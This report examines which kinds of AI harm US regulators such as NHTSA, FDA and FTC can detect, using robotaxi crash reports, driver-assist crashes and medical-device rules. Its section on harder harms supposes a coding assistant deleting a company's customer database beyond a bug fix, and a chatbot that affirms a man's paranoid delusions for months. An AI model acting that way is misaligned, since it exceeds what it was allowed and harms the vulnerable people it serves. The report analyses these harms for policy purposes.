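# Which kinds of AI harm existing regulators can see and which they cannot

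## What a regulator needs in order to see a harm

A regulator is a public body that a legislature has given legal powers over an industry, product or kind of conduct. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food, drugs and medical devices, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household goods, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues business practices that cheat or injure consumers. Artificial intelligence cuts across these divisions. AI software drives taxis, reads X-rays, scores loan applications and talks at length with people about their private lives, but Congress has not put any federal regulator in charge of AI as such. When one of these systems hurts somebody, the agency that ought to find out is usually one that Congress set up for another purpose.

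An agency that never learns of an injury cannot punish anyone for it or write a sensible rule to prevent the next one. Whether the agency can learn of injuries is therefore a narrower question than whether the law is good enough, and it comes first.

### Where an agency's powers come from

US agencies "possess only the authority that Congress has provided", in the Supreme Court's words, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), so they have no general power to protect the public. Statutes determine what each agency may look at, which injuries it may act on and what tools it has.

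The 1966 act behind NHTSA, for example, covers motor vehicles and their equipment, including tires and child seats. It addresses unreasonable risks of crashes and of death or injury in them. The agency's tools include safety standards, investigations and recalls, with repairs at the maker's expense. The area such a statute covers is the agency's jurisdiction, or *remit*. Its limits can look arbitrary when a technology is used across many sectors. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that the Federal Communications Commission might have authority over AI in telecommunications but not over the same AI in a hospital or a bank.

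### Five conditions

For an agency to see a harm, five conditions must hold. The product, firm or conduct must fall within its remit. The injury must be a *recognised harm*, meaning one that the statute lets the agency act on. A *signal* must reach the agency, whether a complaint, a company's report or a data feed. The agency needs *compulsory power*, the legal means to make a firm hand over documents, logs or testimony, or let inspectors in. It also needs *attribution*, meaning enough data and expertise to show that the product caused the harm. Each of these conditions has failed with ordinary products while the other four held.

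The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) cannot seek a recall of a pistol that goes off when someone drops it, because its statute excludes firearms and ammunition from the definition of "consumer product". It works with manufacturers to recall infant toys, power tools and even bulletproof vests, and it once sued the maker of Daisy airguns to force a recall of 7.5 million of them. *Let Us Make Guns Safer* (Robinson, 2016), a complaint by a serving commissioner, made clear that little else was missing. The commission had engineers and recall procedures, and since 1993 it had been collecting emergency-room records of shootings for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. About 22 percent of the injuries in those records were unintentional, but the commission could not publish the records or put them to full use in making guns safer. Members of both houses of Congress were still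 introducing bills to delete the exclusion in 2026, according to an index entry, GovInfo's *Consumer Product Safety Act*.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) clearly has authority over cars and takes complaints by phone and online, but it will not help an owner whose door panels rust through. Congress told it to prevent crashes and injuries, and its booklet *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* explains that panel rust, bad paint, heavy oil consumption and a broken air conditioner do not count as safety defects. The owner's loss is real and easy to trace, and the agency could probably work out why the metal failed, but the harm falls outside its mandate.

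Sometimes a regulator lacks only the signal that a harm is occurring. Between March 2018 and October 2022, Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports of one of its treadmills speeding up, stopping or changing pace unexpectedly, and at least 71 of the reports involved an injury. A treadmill is a consumer product, a fall is a textbook injury, and the company knew enough about the fault to change its production twice in 2021. Federal law required it to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately, but it did not, according to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), and the recall came only in October 2022. The penalty may make other firms quicker to report, but early warnings still accumulate in the manufacturer's files, where the agency cannot see them.

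An inspection of a peanut butter factory shows how compulsory power can fail. FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2005) describes an inspector's visit that February to a ConAgra plant in Sylvester, Georgia, after an anonymous complaint alleged, among other things, microbial problems there the previous October. The managers confirmed that they had held back and destroyed some product that month, but would not give the exact reason or the amount. Citing corporate policy, they also refused to show the plant's written testing procedures. The inspector saw clean test results for two October dates, sampled jars made on the day of the visit and left without issuing a formal list of objections.

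Two years later, health officials traced a national salmonella outbreak to the plant, and the CDC eventually linked more than 700 cases to it. A ConAgra subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $11.2 million in a fine and forfeiture. It admitted that routine tests in October 2004 had found salmonella in finished peanut butter, according to the Department of Justice's *Conagra Subsidiary Sentenced in Connection with Outbreak of Salmonella Poisoning*.

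In 2005, the FDA could demand records about a specific food only if it reasonably believed that the food was adulterated and dangerous, according to FDA's *Inspection & Compliance*. This was circular, because the records were the most likely source of grounds for that belief. Congress widened the power in 2011 and also gave the agency access to firms' written safety plans. Seeing the October tests would have shown the FDA where to look, but might still not have prevented the outbreak, because the company also admitted that some employees who read later tests did not know how to interpret them.

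Regulators can also detect a harm without being able to attribute it, as happens, again, with some food poisoning outbreaks. Laboratories compare bacteria from patients in different states, so officials often know that a single outbreak is under way before they know what is causing it. In 2024 the CDC and its partners confirmed 62 multistate outbreaks and found a confirmed or suspected source for 45 of them, according to CDC's *Summary of Possible Multistate Enteric (Intestinal) Disease Outbreaks in 2024*. In the other 17, no agency could ask for a recall because nobody knew which company to ask.

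### Powers, staff and money

For seeing harm, an agency's power to investigate matters more than its power to make rules, and an agency may have plenty of one and little of the other. The power to make rules lets it tell firms in advance what they must do, as NHTSA does with its standards for brakes and seat belts. The power to investigate lets it issue subpoenas, conduct audits and demand documents. Sharma and Rozenshtein regard this as the government's main way to get past trade secrecy in the AI industry, where companies keep their data sets, algorithms and internal decisions to themselves. The alternative is to wait for a whistleblower, who may lose a career for coming forward.

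Neither power comes with staff or money, because Congress votes on funding separately. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many agencies as chronically underfunded and unable to match what technology companies pay the experts they both want. Each new president can also appoint agency heads with different priorities. An agency may therefore have the legal authority to act but lack the capacity to do so in a given year.

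The FDA has issued rules under the 2011 food law but fell behind on the inspections the law requires. The law set how often the agency must inspect domestic food plants and how many foreign plants it must inspect, and the FDA cautioned that yearly funding would affect how fast it could comply. *Food Safety* (2026), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counts nine rules issued under the law since 2015. A 2025 GAO report found that the FDA had missed its targets for both domestic and foreign inspections, according to SeafoodSource's *US watchdog* (2026). Inspections need a large field staff, which rulemaking does not.

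*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) found that the Federal Aviation Administration's legal powers generally extend to AI in cockpits and air traffic control. But the agency needed to update its procedures, and it was short of both staff who understand AI and agreed tests of whether an AI system is safe. Other agencies seemed likely to face the same shortages. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has deep technical knowledge and publishes guidance on AI, but it cannot make a company follow the guidance or hand over documents.

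A regulator also differs from an investigative board, though both may examine the same accident. The FAA can fine an airline or ground its aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the crash, can only subpoena evidence, publish a probable cause and recommend changes, which the FAA may decline. Such a board is often better than the regulator at seeing what went wrong, because it does not have to prove that anybody broke a rule. Food poisoning outbreaks involve a looser version of this division, in which the CDC helps find the source and the FDA or another regulator deals with the company.

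### Four harder kinds of harm

Crashes, poisonings and frauds fit these statutes reasonably well, but four main kinds of AI harm fit them badly.

*Psychological harm* is damage to a person's mental health or emotional life, such as delusion, dependence or suicidal thinking. It can be hard to distinguish from harmless behaviour. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that an observer can easily mistake heavy use for addiction, or the reverse.

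*Diffuse harm* is tiny for each person or shows up only in statistics, so no single incident reveals it. A pricing program that overcharges two million customers by a dollar a month takes $24 million from them in a year, perhaps without any of them noticing.

*Epistemic harm* is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, or to the information they share. Fake images cause it when they deceive people, and also when they become so common that a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

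*Agentic harm* comes from actions an AI system takes on its own that no person asked for. For example, an AI coding assistant might delete a company's customer database when the engineer asked it only to fix a bug.

An agency can investigate a systemic risk without identifying a victim, whereas a private plaintiff must show a concrete injury of their own. This advantage matters most when the harm is diffuse, though someone at the agency still has to notice it.

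### A car and a chatbot

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a junction and breaks a pedestrian's leg. The taxi is a motor vehicle, so it falls within NHTSA's remit. The statute defines safety as protecting the public, which includes people outside the car, and it clearly covers a broken leg. The signal is strong because the crash leads to an ambulance call and a police report, and federal rules require the company to report it. NHTSA can obtain the company's records of crashes, complaints and injuries. If it finds a defect, it can order a recall and defend the order in court, where it carries the burden of proof.

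Attribution takes the most work. Investigators need the car's sensor logs, and staff who can read them, to decide whether the software erred or the pedestrian stepped out too late for any driver to stop. Showing that a fault extends beyond one car is easier. A safety defect in NHTSA's sense is generally one that may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design, and the cars in a fleet normally run the same software, so a fault in one is very probably in all of them.

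Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages. The replies agree with him and point to patterns in whatever evidence he types in. This goes on most nights for five months. By then he has left his job and stopped speaking to his sister.

Regulators have some authority over chatbots, but it is limited. The CPSC's statute covers an "article" that a firm produces or distributes for consumers, and applying that word to a website that generates text would invite a legal challenge. The FDA has authority only if the company intended a medical use. Corrigan and colleagues, who want existing agencies to govern most AI, concede that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any of them. The FTC has broader authority because it covers commercial conduct rather than a list of products. Curl and Rozenshtein note that it has already opened an inquiry into seven large chatbot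 companies.

The first real difficulty is recognised harm. Unless the company made false promises about its product, the FTC would have to show that its conduct was unfair, which first requires a substantial injury. The company has not taken the man's savings or physically harmed him. A lawyer could argue either way about whether five months of deepening delusion is a legal injury. If it is not, the FTC is in roughly the same position with this man as NHTSA is with the owner of the rusty car.

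Suppose it does count. Nothing happened on any single night that anyone would think to report, and the man believes that the chatbot is the only one who understands him. A complaint, if one comes, will probably come from his sister. The FTC could then compel the company to produce the conversations, which would give it a fuller record than most crash investigators get. But a record of what the man and the chatbot wrote cannot show what he would have come to believe without the chatbot. People suspected their neighbours of plotting long before chatbots existed, and an illness of this sort usually has several causes.

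The first difficulty in the chatbot case is therefore establishing a recognised harm, which comes before the harder work of finding out what happened. This conclusion is provisional, and later sections test it against the FTC's powers and the cases so far.

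## Road vehicles and compulsory crash reports

Road vehicles are probably the AI products most visible to a federal regulator, mainly because in June 2021 NHTSA ordered a list of companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The agency would have learned about the driverless taxi in the earlier example from these reports even if the pedestrian had never complained.

### The standing order

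NHTSA's governing statute lets it require any person to file reports or answer questions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies that power to carmakers, equipment makers and the operators of driverless fleets. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA has served with it, including Ford, Bentley and the chip makers Nvidia and Qualcomm.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a Waymo taxi. A *Level 2* system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. Ford's BlueCruise is one. A crash on a public road falls under the order if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if the crash had one of these results:

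| System | Result of the crash | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Automated driving only | A vehicle towed away | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Automated driving only | Damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |

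NHTSA considers a company to know about a crash once a news story or lawsuit has brought it to the company's attention, even if the company has not yet checked the facts. A car can count as "involved" in somebody else's collision without touching anything, if its braking or steering allegedly contributed. The penalty for a late, incomplete or false report can reach $27,874 per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for.

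Some reports cover minor crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a June 2025 report that describes a Waymo car catching its underside on a raised gate track in a parking lot in Chandler, Arizona, at 10 miles per hour. Waymo reported no injuries. The crash qualified for the five-day deadline because a tow truck took a vehicle away.

The 2025 version loosened the earlier ones. Companies now have five days, instead of one, to report a death, a hospital trip or an injured pedestrian. Monthly reports on driverless cars used to cover minor damage without a dollar threshold. For Level 2 cars, a tow-away no longer triggers a report by itself. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the department should have strengthened the program instead of scaling it back.

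The longer deadline made little difference when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo contacted the agency that day and filed its required report on January 28. The order would have allowed Waymo to wait the full five days before telling NHTSA about the crash.

In 2026, NHTSA invited comments on extending and modifying compulsory crash reporting, and Consumer Reports (2026) was among those that responded. A Department of Transportation filing that year still listed the 2025 version of the requirement as the latest. That version requires reporting for three years from April 2025.

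### From crash reports to a recall

On May 13, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo's driving software. This is the first formal stage of a defect investigation. The agency had 22 reports of odd or possibly unlawful driving, 17 of them collisions, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). Waymo had reported its collisions under the standing order, but NHTSA said when it opened the case that it had found other incidents, such as cars driving in the opposing lane near oncoming traffic, in publicly available reports.

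Ten days later the agency sent Waymo a list of questions, citing seven collisions with chains or other barriers, and followed it with a second letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2*. Waymo released improved software on November 7, 2024, and had updated every affected car by December 26, but it did not announce the recall until May 2025. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles, and Waymo disclosed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and late 2024, according to Carrier Management (2025). None injured anybody. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one that followed a collision with a utility pole.

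Legally, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a free remedy, and it does not require anyone to bring a car in. No car was still running the software covered by this recall, but the recall put the defect and the number of collisions on the public record. NHTSA never had to order it, though its power to do so presumably helped bring it about.

The case also shows how long a pattern can take to attract attention. The first of the 16 collisions happened in 2022, when the standing order was already in force. If Waymo reported the early collisions on time, NHTSA had those reports for a year or more before it opened a case.

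### The report that left out the dragging

Crash reports come from the company whose product is under suspicion, so their value depends on its candor. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

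Cruise's written report reached NHTSA the next day, within the deadline then in force. It did not mention the dragging, which was the clearest failure of Cruise's own software, although Cruise staff already knew about it. A follow-up report also left it out. Anyone reading only these reports would have concluded that a human driver had caused the crash and that the Cruise car had little chance of avoiding it.

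The omission came to light within weeks, because video of the whole event existed and several regulators were asking about the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. That November, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

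A legal duty to report therefore works best when the regulator has another way to check what happened. The 2025 order still requires only a completed form, although requiring video with every serious report would be the obvious safeguard after Cruise. NHTSA has to request the recordings separately, once it has a reason to want them.

### What the NTSB adds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the Department of Transportation, investigates air crashes and only a small number of road crashes. Its investigations can go much deeper than a reporting form, as they did after two crashes in early 2024.

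On February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E on an interstate in San Antonio, Texas, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles per hour, killing the Honda's driver. On March 3, another Mach-E in Philadelphia hit a stopped car at about 72 miles per hour in a 45-mile-per-hour work zone and pushed it into a second car, killing the drivers of both struck cars. Both Fords were running BlueCruise in hands-free mode, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

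NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that the driver in the San Antonio crash spent four of the final five seconds looking at the navigation screen. He glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each glance reset the timer on Ford's distraction alert. For the Philadelphia crash, investigators had a volunteer sit in an identical car and hold a phone on top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the monitoring system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield.

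The board found that both drivers had been distracted and had relied too much on the automation, and that the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol. It also found that the limits of Ford's system contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford contributed to the Philadelphia crash by letting drivers speed while using the system. An inquiry confined to defects could easily have attributed the Philadelphia crash to the drunk driver and missed Ford's part in it.

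The investigation also showed that NHTSA's crash reports are limited by what the company itself knows. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB called. It then reported both, as the order required. Ford's cars sent the company some data, but not whether an air bag had gone off.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit automatically. Tesla's system may also crash more often, but the board thought a gap this large suggested another cause and concluded that such crashes are probably underreported. The order requires companies to report the crashes they learn about but not to build systems for detecting them,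 so an automaker whose cars transmit less data will look safer.

Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the cars' data, and without it they could not even have established that BlueCruise was on. The BlueCruise recorder in one of the two cars had failed to capture the crash, and the recorder in the other kept only two seconds from before the impact. By contrast, the European Union has required new models of passenger car since July 2022, and all new passenger cars since July 2024, to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

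The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar recording and automatic crash notices to the manufacturer. The board cannot order these measures itself, because Congress gave regulatory power to the Department of Transportation and kept the board separate so that it could criticize both the regulator and the industry. The transportation secretary must by law answer a recommendation in writing within 90 days, but if the answer is no, the board can do little except publish its disapproval. In 2017 it asked for carmakers to report crashes and miles driven under automation, and in 2026 it closed that request with the grade "unacceptable". NHTSA had dropped a planned step toward better recording rules in 2025.

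NHTSA responded to the 2026 report that it already had three BlueCruise investigations open and would review the recommendations, according to Shepardson, a Reuters reporter. So the board's findings may still contribute to a recall if NHTSA chooses to use them.

### Waymo on the freeway

California acted faster than NHTSA in November 2026 because it had a different power. The trouble began in April, when Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones around Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) reported these figures from a recall that Waymo decided on in June. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, according to a copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

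*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on November 11 the California DMV added a freeway ban to Waymo's operating permit, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide.

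No one had been hurt in the closed lanes, and the cars had hit nothing. The DMV could still act because it issues the permit and can restrict it. NHTSA issues no such permits to robotaxi companies, so it would have had to establish a defect to force a change. Waymo made that unnecessary by filing two recalls on November 19, each covering all 4,488 cars in the fleet.

The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software fix when it filed the recall, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The second concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on November 6.

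### Near misses, blocked roads and miles driven

Under the standing order, a crash requires a physical impact. A driverless car that passes a stopped school bus while children are getting off has broken the law and perhaps come close to killing someone, but the company does not have to file a crash report. NHTSA opened an investigation after one such incident in 2025. It wrote that earlier incidents were very likely, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. NHTSA had to estimate this because nobody was required to count such incidents.

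The count came from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 cases in a letter. An NHTSA official cited that letter in a November 2025 email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo recalled the software in December. The NTSB began its own investigation, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the fix. NHTSA does not have to approve a software remedy before a company installs it, so the agency may learn that one has failed only through more incidents.

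Regulators have even more difficulty detecting harm from blocked roads. A driverless taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may lead to a death several streets away without hitting anything. San Francisco's fire department kept its own log of such obstructions in 2023. NHTSA could treat a car stalled in a traffic lane as a crash risk, but the delay to the fire engine is a different kind of harm and may fall outside the agency's statute.

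The order does not collect mileage either, so NHTSA can count a company's crashes but cannot calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The reports are therefore not enough to check the strongest claim in the industry's favor. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had found its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

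To check the figure, a regulator would need Waymo's miles broken down by city, road type and time of day, because a quiet suburb at noon is safer than a city center at midnight. It would also need human crash rates for the same streets and hours, using the same definition of an injury. Those rates are hard to get because police records miss many minor crashes that drivers settle between themselves, while Waymo has to report even small ones. Finally, the regulator would have to sample Waymo's logs to confirm that the company had counted every crash and classified it correctly.

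If human drivers on those roads have four injury crashes per million miles, an 82 percent reduction gives Waymo 0.72. If the true human rate were three, the reduction would be 76 percent, and if it were two, 64 percent. Moderately overestimating the human crash rate would exaggerate Waymo's advantage but not create it, so the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people is probably right.

A fleet's record over 270 million miles is too short to show whether it causes fewer deaths than ordinary traffic. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and a fleet could have fewer by chance. NHTSA could probably demand mileage figures under the same power it uses to require crash reports. It has obtained Waymo's total mileage during investigations, but has not made every company report mileage routinely.

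## Medical devices and the test of intended use

The FDA's authority over a program depends on its *intended use*, meaning what the company wants people to do with it, and the best evidence of that is usually the company's own claims. Two firms can therefore sell the same program, one as a medical device and the other as an ordinary app, and only the first will have to tell the FDA when the program goes wrong. A software company can sometimes avoid FDA oversight by changing its advertising, but a robotaxi company cannot avoid NHTSA this way because a car is a motor vehicle whatever its maker calls it.

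The statute defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant "or other similar or related article" intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. FDA regulations let the agency infer intent from a product's design and distribution as well as its labels and advertising, so a disclaimer does not settle what the product is intended for. In practice, however, a company that makes no medical claims usually stays outside the agency's remit.

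Within its remit, the FDA has strong powers to investigate. Device makers must keep records of complaints and injuries and let inspectors read and copy them, so a refusal like ConAgra's would be unlawful.

### The software that Congress took out

In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" that has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), whether such a product counts as a device depends largely on how the company words its claims. A company may claim that its app helps people relax or manage stress, but if it claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the app is a device. It may make the intermediate claim that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety".

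The policy covers only low-risk products. A product is not low-risk if it pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology that could hurt someone unless specific controls are in place. The FDA's examples of such technologies are physical, such as tanning lamps and skin lasers, and give little guidance on whether a conversation can be a high-risk technology.

The FDA does not intend to check whether qualifying products are devices or to enforce the device rules for them, including the rule on reporting injuries. The policy spares small companies a good deal of paperwork, but the FDA has given up its main way of learning about harm from these products.

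The January 6, 2026 version of the FDA's general wellness guidance widened the category of wellness products. A wristband that estimates blood pressure or blood glucose without breaking the skin can now qualify if the maker intends the numbers solely for wellness and has validated any that look like clinical readings. The wristband may also tell a user that seeing a professional could help, as long as the notice does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

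Congress also removed some *clinical decision support*, which is software that advises health professionals about patients, from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. It must not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional, and it must let that professional review the basis for each one, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

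The FDA reads the last two criteria strictly. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails the third. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the program's reasoning and is more likely to accept its suggestion.

The agency had also held that software offering only one recommendation was directing the doctor instead of advising. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that conditions like this went beyond the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Since January 2026 the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against such software where only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking,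 blood pressure and a blood test can now qualify. If the same program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, it remains a device the agency will oversee.

The FDA made both changes without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The next day the agency also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. When the agency reissued the decision-support guidance with a small correction on January 29, the text still listed the withdrawn document among the policies it would follow.

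### One answer about chest pain, sold three ways

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had pressure in his chest for an hour. Somebody describes his symptoms to an AI model and asks whether the cause could be his heart. The model's answer, that a strained muscle is much more likely, is wrong. The man goes home and has a serious heart attack that night.

In the first version, a company sells the model to emergency departments as software that uses reports of heart tracings and blood tests to identify likely heart attacks. The FDA gives almost exactly this product as an example of a device, because it produces a specific diagnosis for an urgent decision. The company needs the agency's permission to sell it, usually through *clearance*. To clear a product, the agency must find that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

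The hospital must then tell the manufacturer within ten working days that the device may have contributed to a serious injury. If the man dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. The manufacturer must report either outcome to the FDA within 30 days of learning of it, or within five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to the public.

In the second version, another company sells the same model to hospitals as an assistant that suggests possible diagnoses for a doctor to review. The FDA will generally leave such a product alone if it works from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and shows the doctor the basis for its suggestions. The assistant may even name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But if the company markets it for emergencies, such as chest pain that started an hour ago, it is a device.

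A difficult case arises when a company markets an AI assistant for routine clinics, but a doctor on a night shift uses it for an emergency patient. The maker did not intend that use, so device law probably doesn't require anyone to report a resulting error. The FDA could argue that the company sold the assistant to emergency departments knowing doctors would use it this way, but it would first have to learn of the case.

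In the third version, the man asks a general chatbot the question himself. The FDA considers software that gives patients medical recommendations to be a device, and it could pursue a company that advertised its chatbot for checking symptoms. A general assistant will usually fall outside the definition of a device if the company selling it tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis.

| What the company sells | Is it a device? | Who must report the error under device law? |
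|---|---|---|
| Emergency software that identifies heart attacks | Yes | The hospital and the manufacturer |
| An assistant that suggests diagnoses in routine care | No, or the FDA does not enforce the rules | Nobody |
| A general chatbot | Usually not | Nobody |

In all three versions, a doctor or a relative may still send the FDA a voluntary report. But the legal duty is weakest for the man at home, who most needed protection because, unlike the doctors with the heart tracing, he had nothing to check the answer against.

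The intended-use rule keeps the FDA's job manageable. People look up symptoms in textbooks and search engines, and an agency that regulated every source of medical information would have to review an enormous number of books and websites. A general model can also discuss thousands of illnesses, and no company could run a clinical trial for each. But a company can know that many customers ask its chatbot about chest pain and still stay outside the FDA's remit, as long as it doesn't invite those questions.

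### From the bedside to the public database

Reports about devices go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes must report, but doctors' private offices do not have to. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury or a *malfunction*, which is a failure to perform as intended. A malfunction that hurt nobody must still be reported if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

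This system suits devices with parts that can break. When an infusion pump stops, a nurse notices, knows which pump it was and can send it back to the maker. A wrong answer from a diagnostic model looks the same as a right one, and it may not be a malfunction.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a program that gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program has not necessarily failed, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but only someone who can see all 100 results will know.

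A model can also become less accurate without anyone altering it, because the patients change. A hospital in California might adopt a tool that its developers tested in New York, where different chronic illnesses are common. The tool's accuracy may fall, but the hospital would have no single event to report.

Differences in error rates between groups of patients are just as hard to detect from individual reports. Suppose the heart-attack software misses 5 percent of cases in men and 10 percent in women. Each missed case looks like an ordinary mistake. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 400 confirmed heart attacks in each sex to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. The researcher would also need the cases the software got right, which nobody reports.

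Doctors may stop using a bad tool. Babic and colleagues describe an imaginary triage program that emergency staff find useless and learn to ignore. None of them would think of this as a malfunction, so the manufacturer and the FDA might never find out.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues tested the system by matching FDA clearance files to MAUDE. They found 823 cleared AI devices and 943 reports filed about them between 2010 and 2023. Of these reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Neither report of a death indicated that the device was responsible.

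Most of the reports concerned older kinds of failure in a few products. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports, mainly for naming the wrong microbe, and a home blood-glucose monitor accounted for another 275. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports. That cannot be right, because the four most reported product types account for 82 percent in the paper's own figures, but the reports are clearly concentrated.

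None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32 percent gave no date, compared with about 22 percent of reports on medical devices in general. Location matters for AI because the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Manufacturers often could not supply the missing details. In one report, the maker of the glucose monitor noted that the user had refused to troubleshoot.

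The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Many of the glucose-monitor reports described mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both described failures to deliver emergency alerts to staff. Like NHTSA's crash reports, MAUDE does not record how much people use each product, so nobody can turn its counts into rates.

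In one case from January 2019, a hospital patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a cleared product that assesses blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been wrong and urgently referred the patient for a heart procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury and traced the error to an analyst instead of the software, so Babic and colleagues regard the report as misclassified. The FDA still learned of the error and its cause from the report. A general chatbot could give the same false reassurance without anyone being required to investigate.

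Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers report every three months on changes to a model's training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use it. These reports would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but less with a gradual change in patients that nobody has noticed.

A larger study suggests that the MAUDE database often gives no warning before a recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. A search of MAUDE and of safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries found nothing on 826 of the devices.

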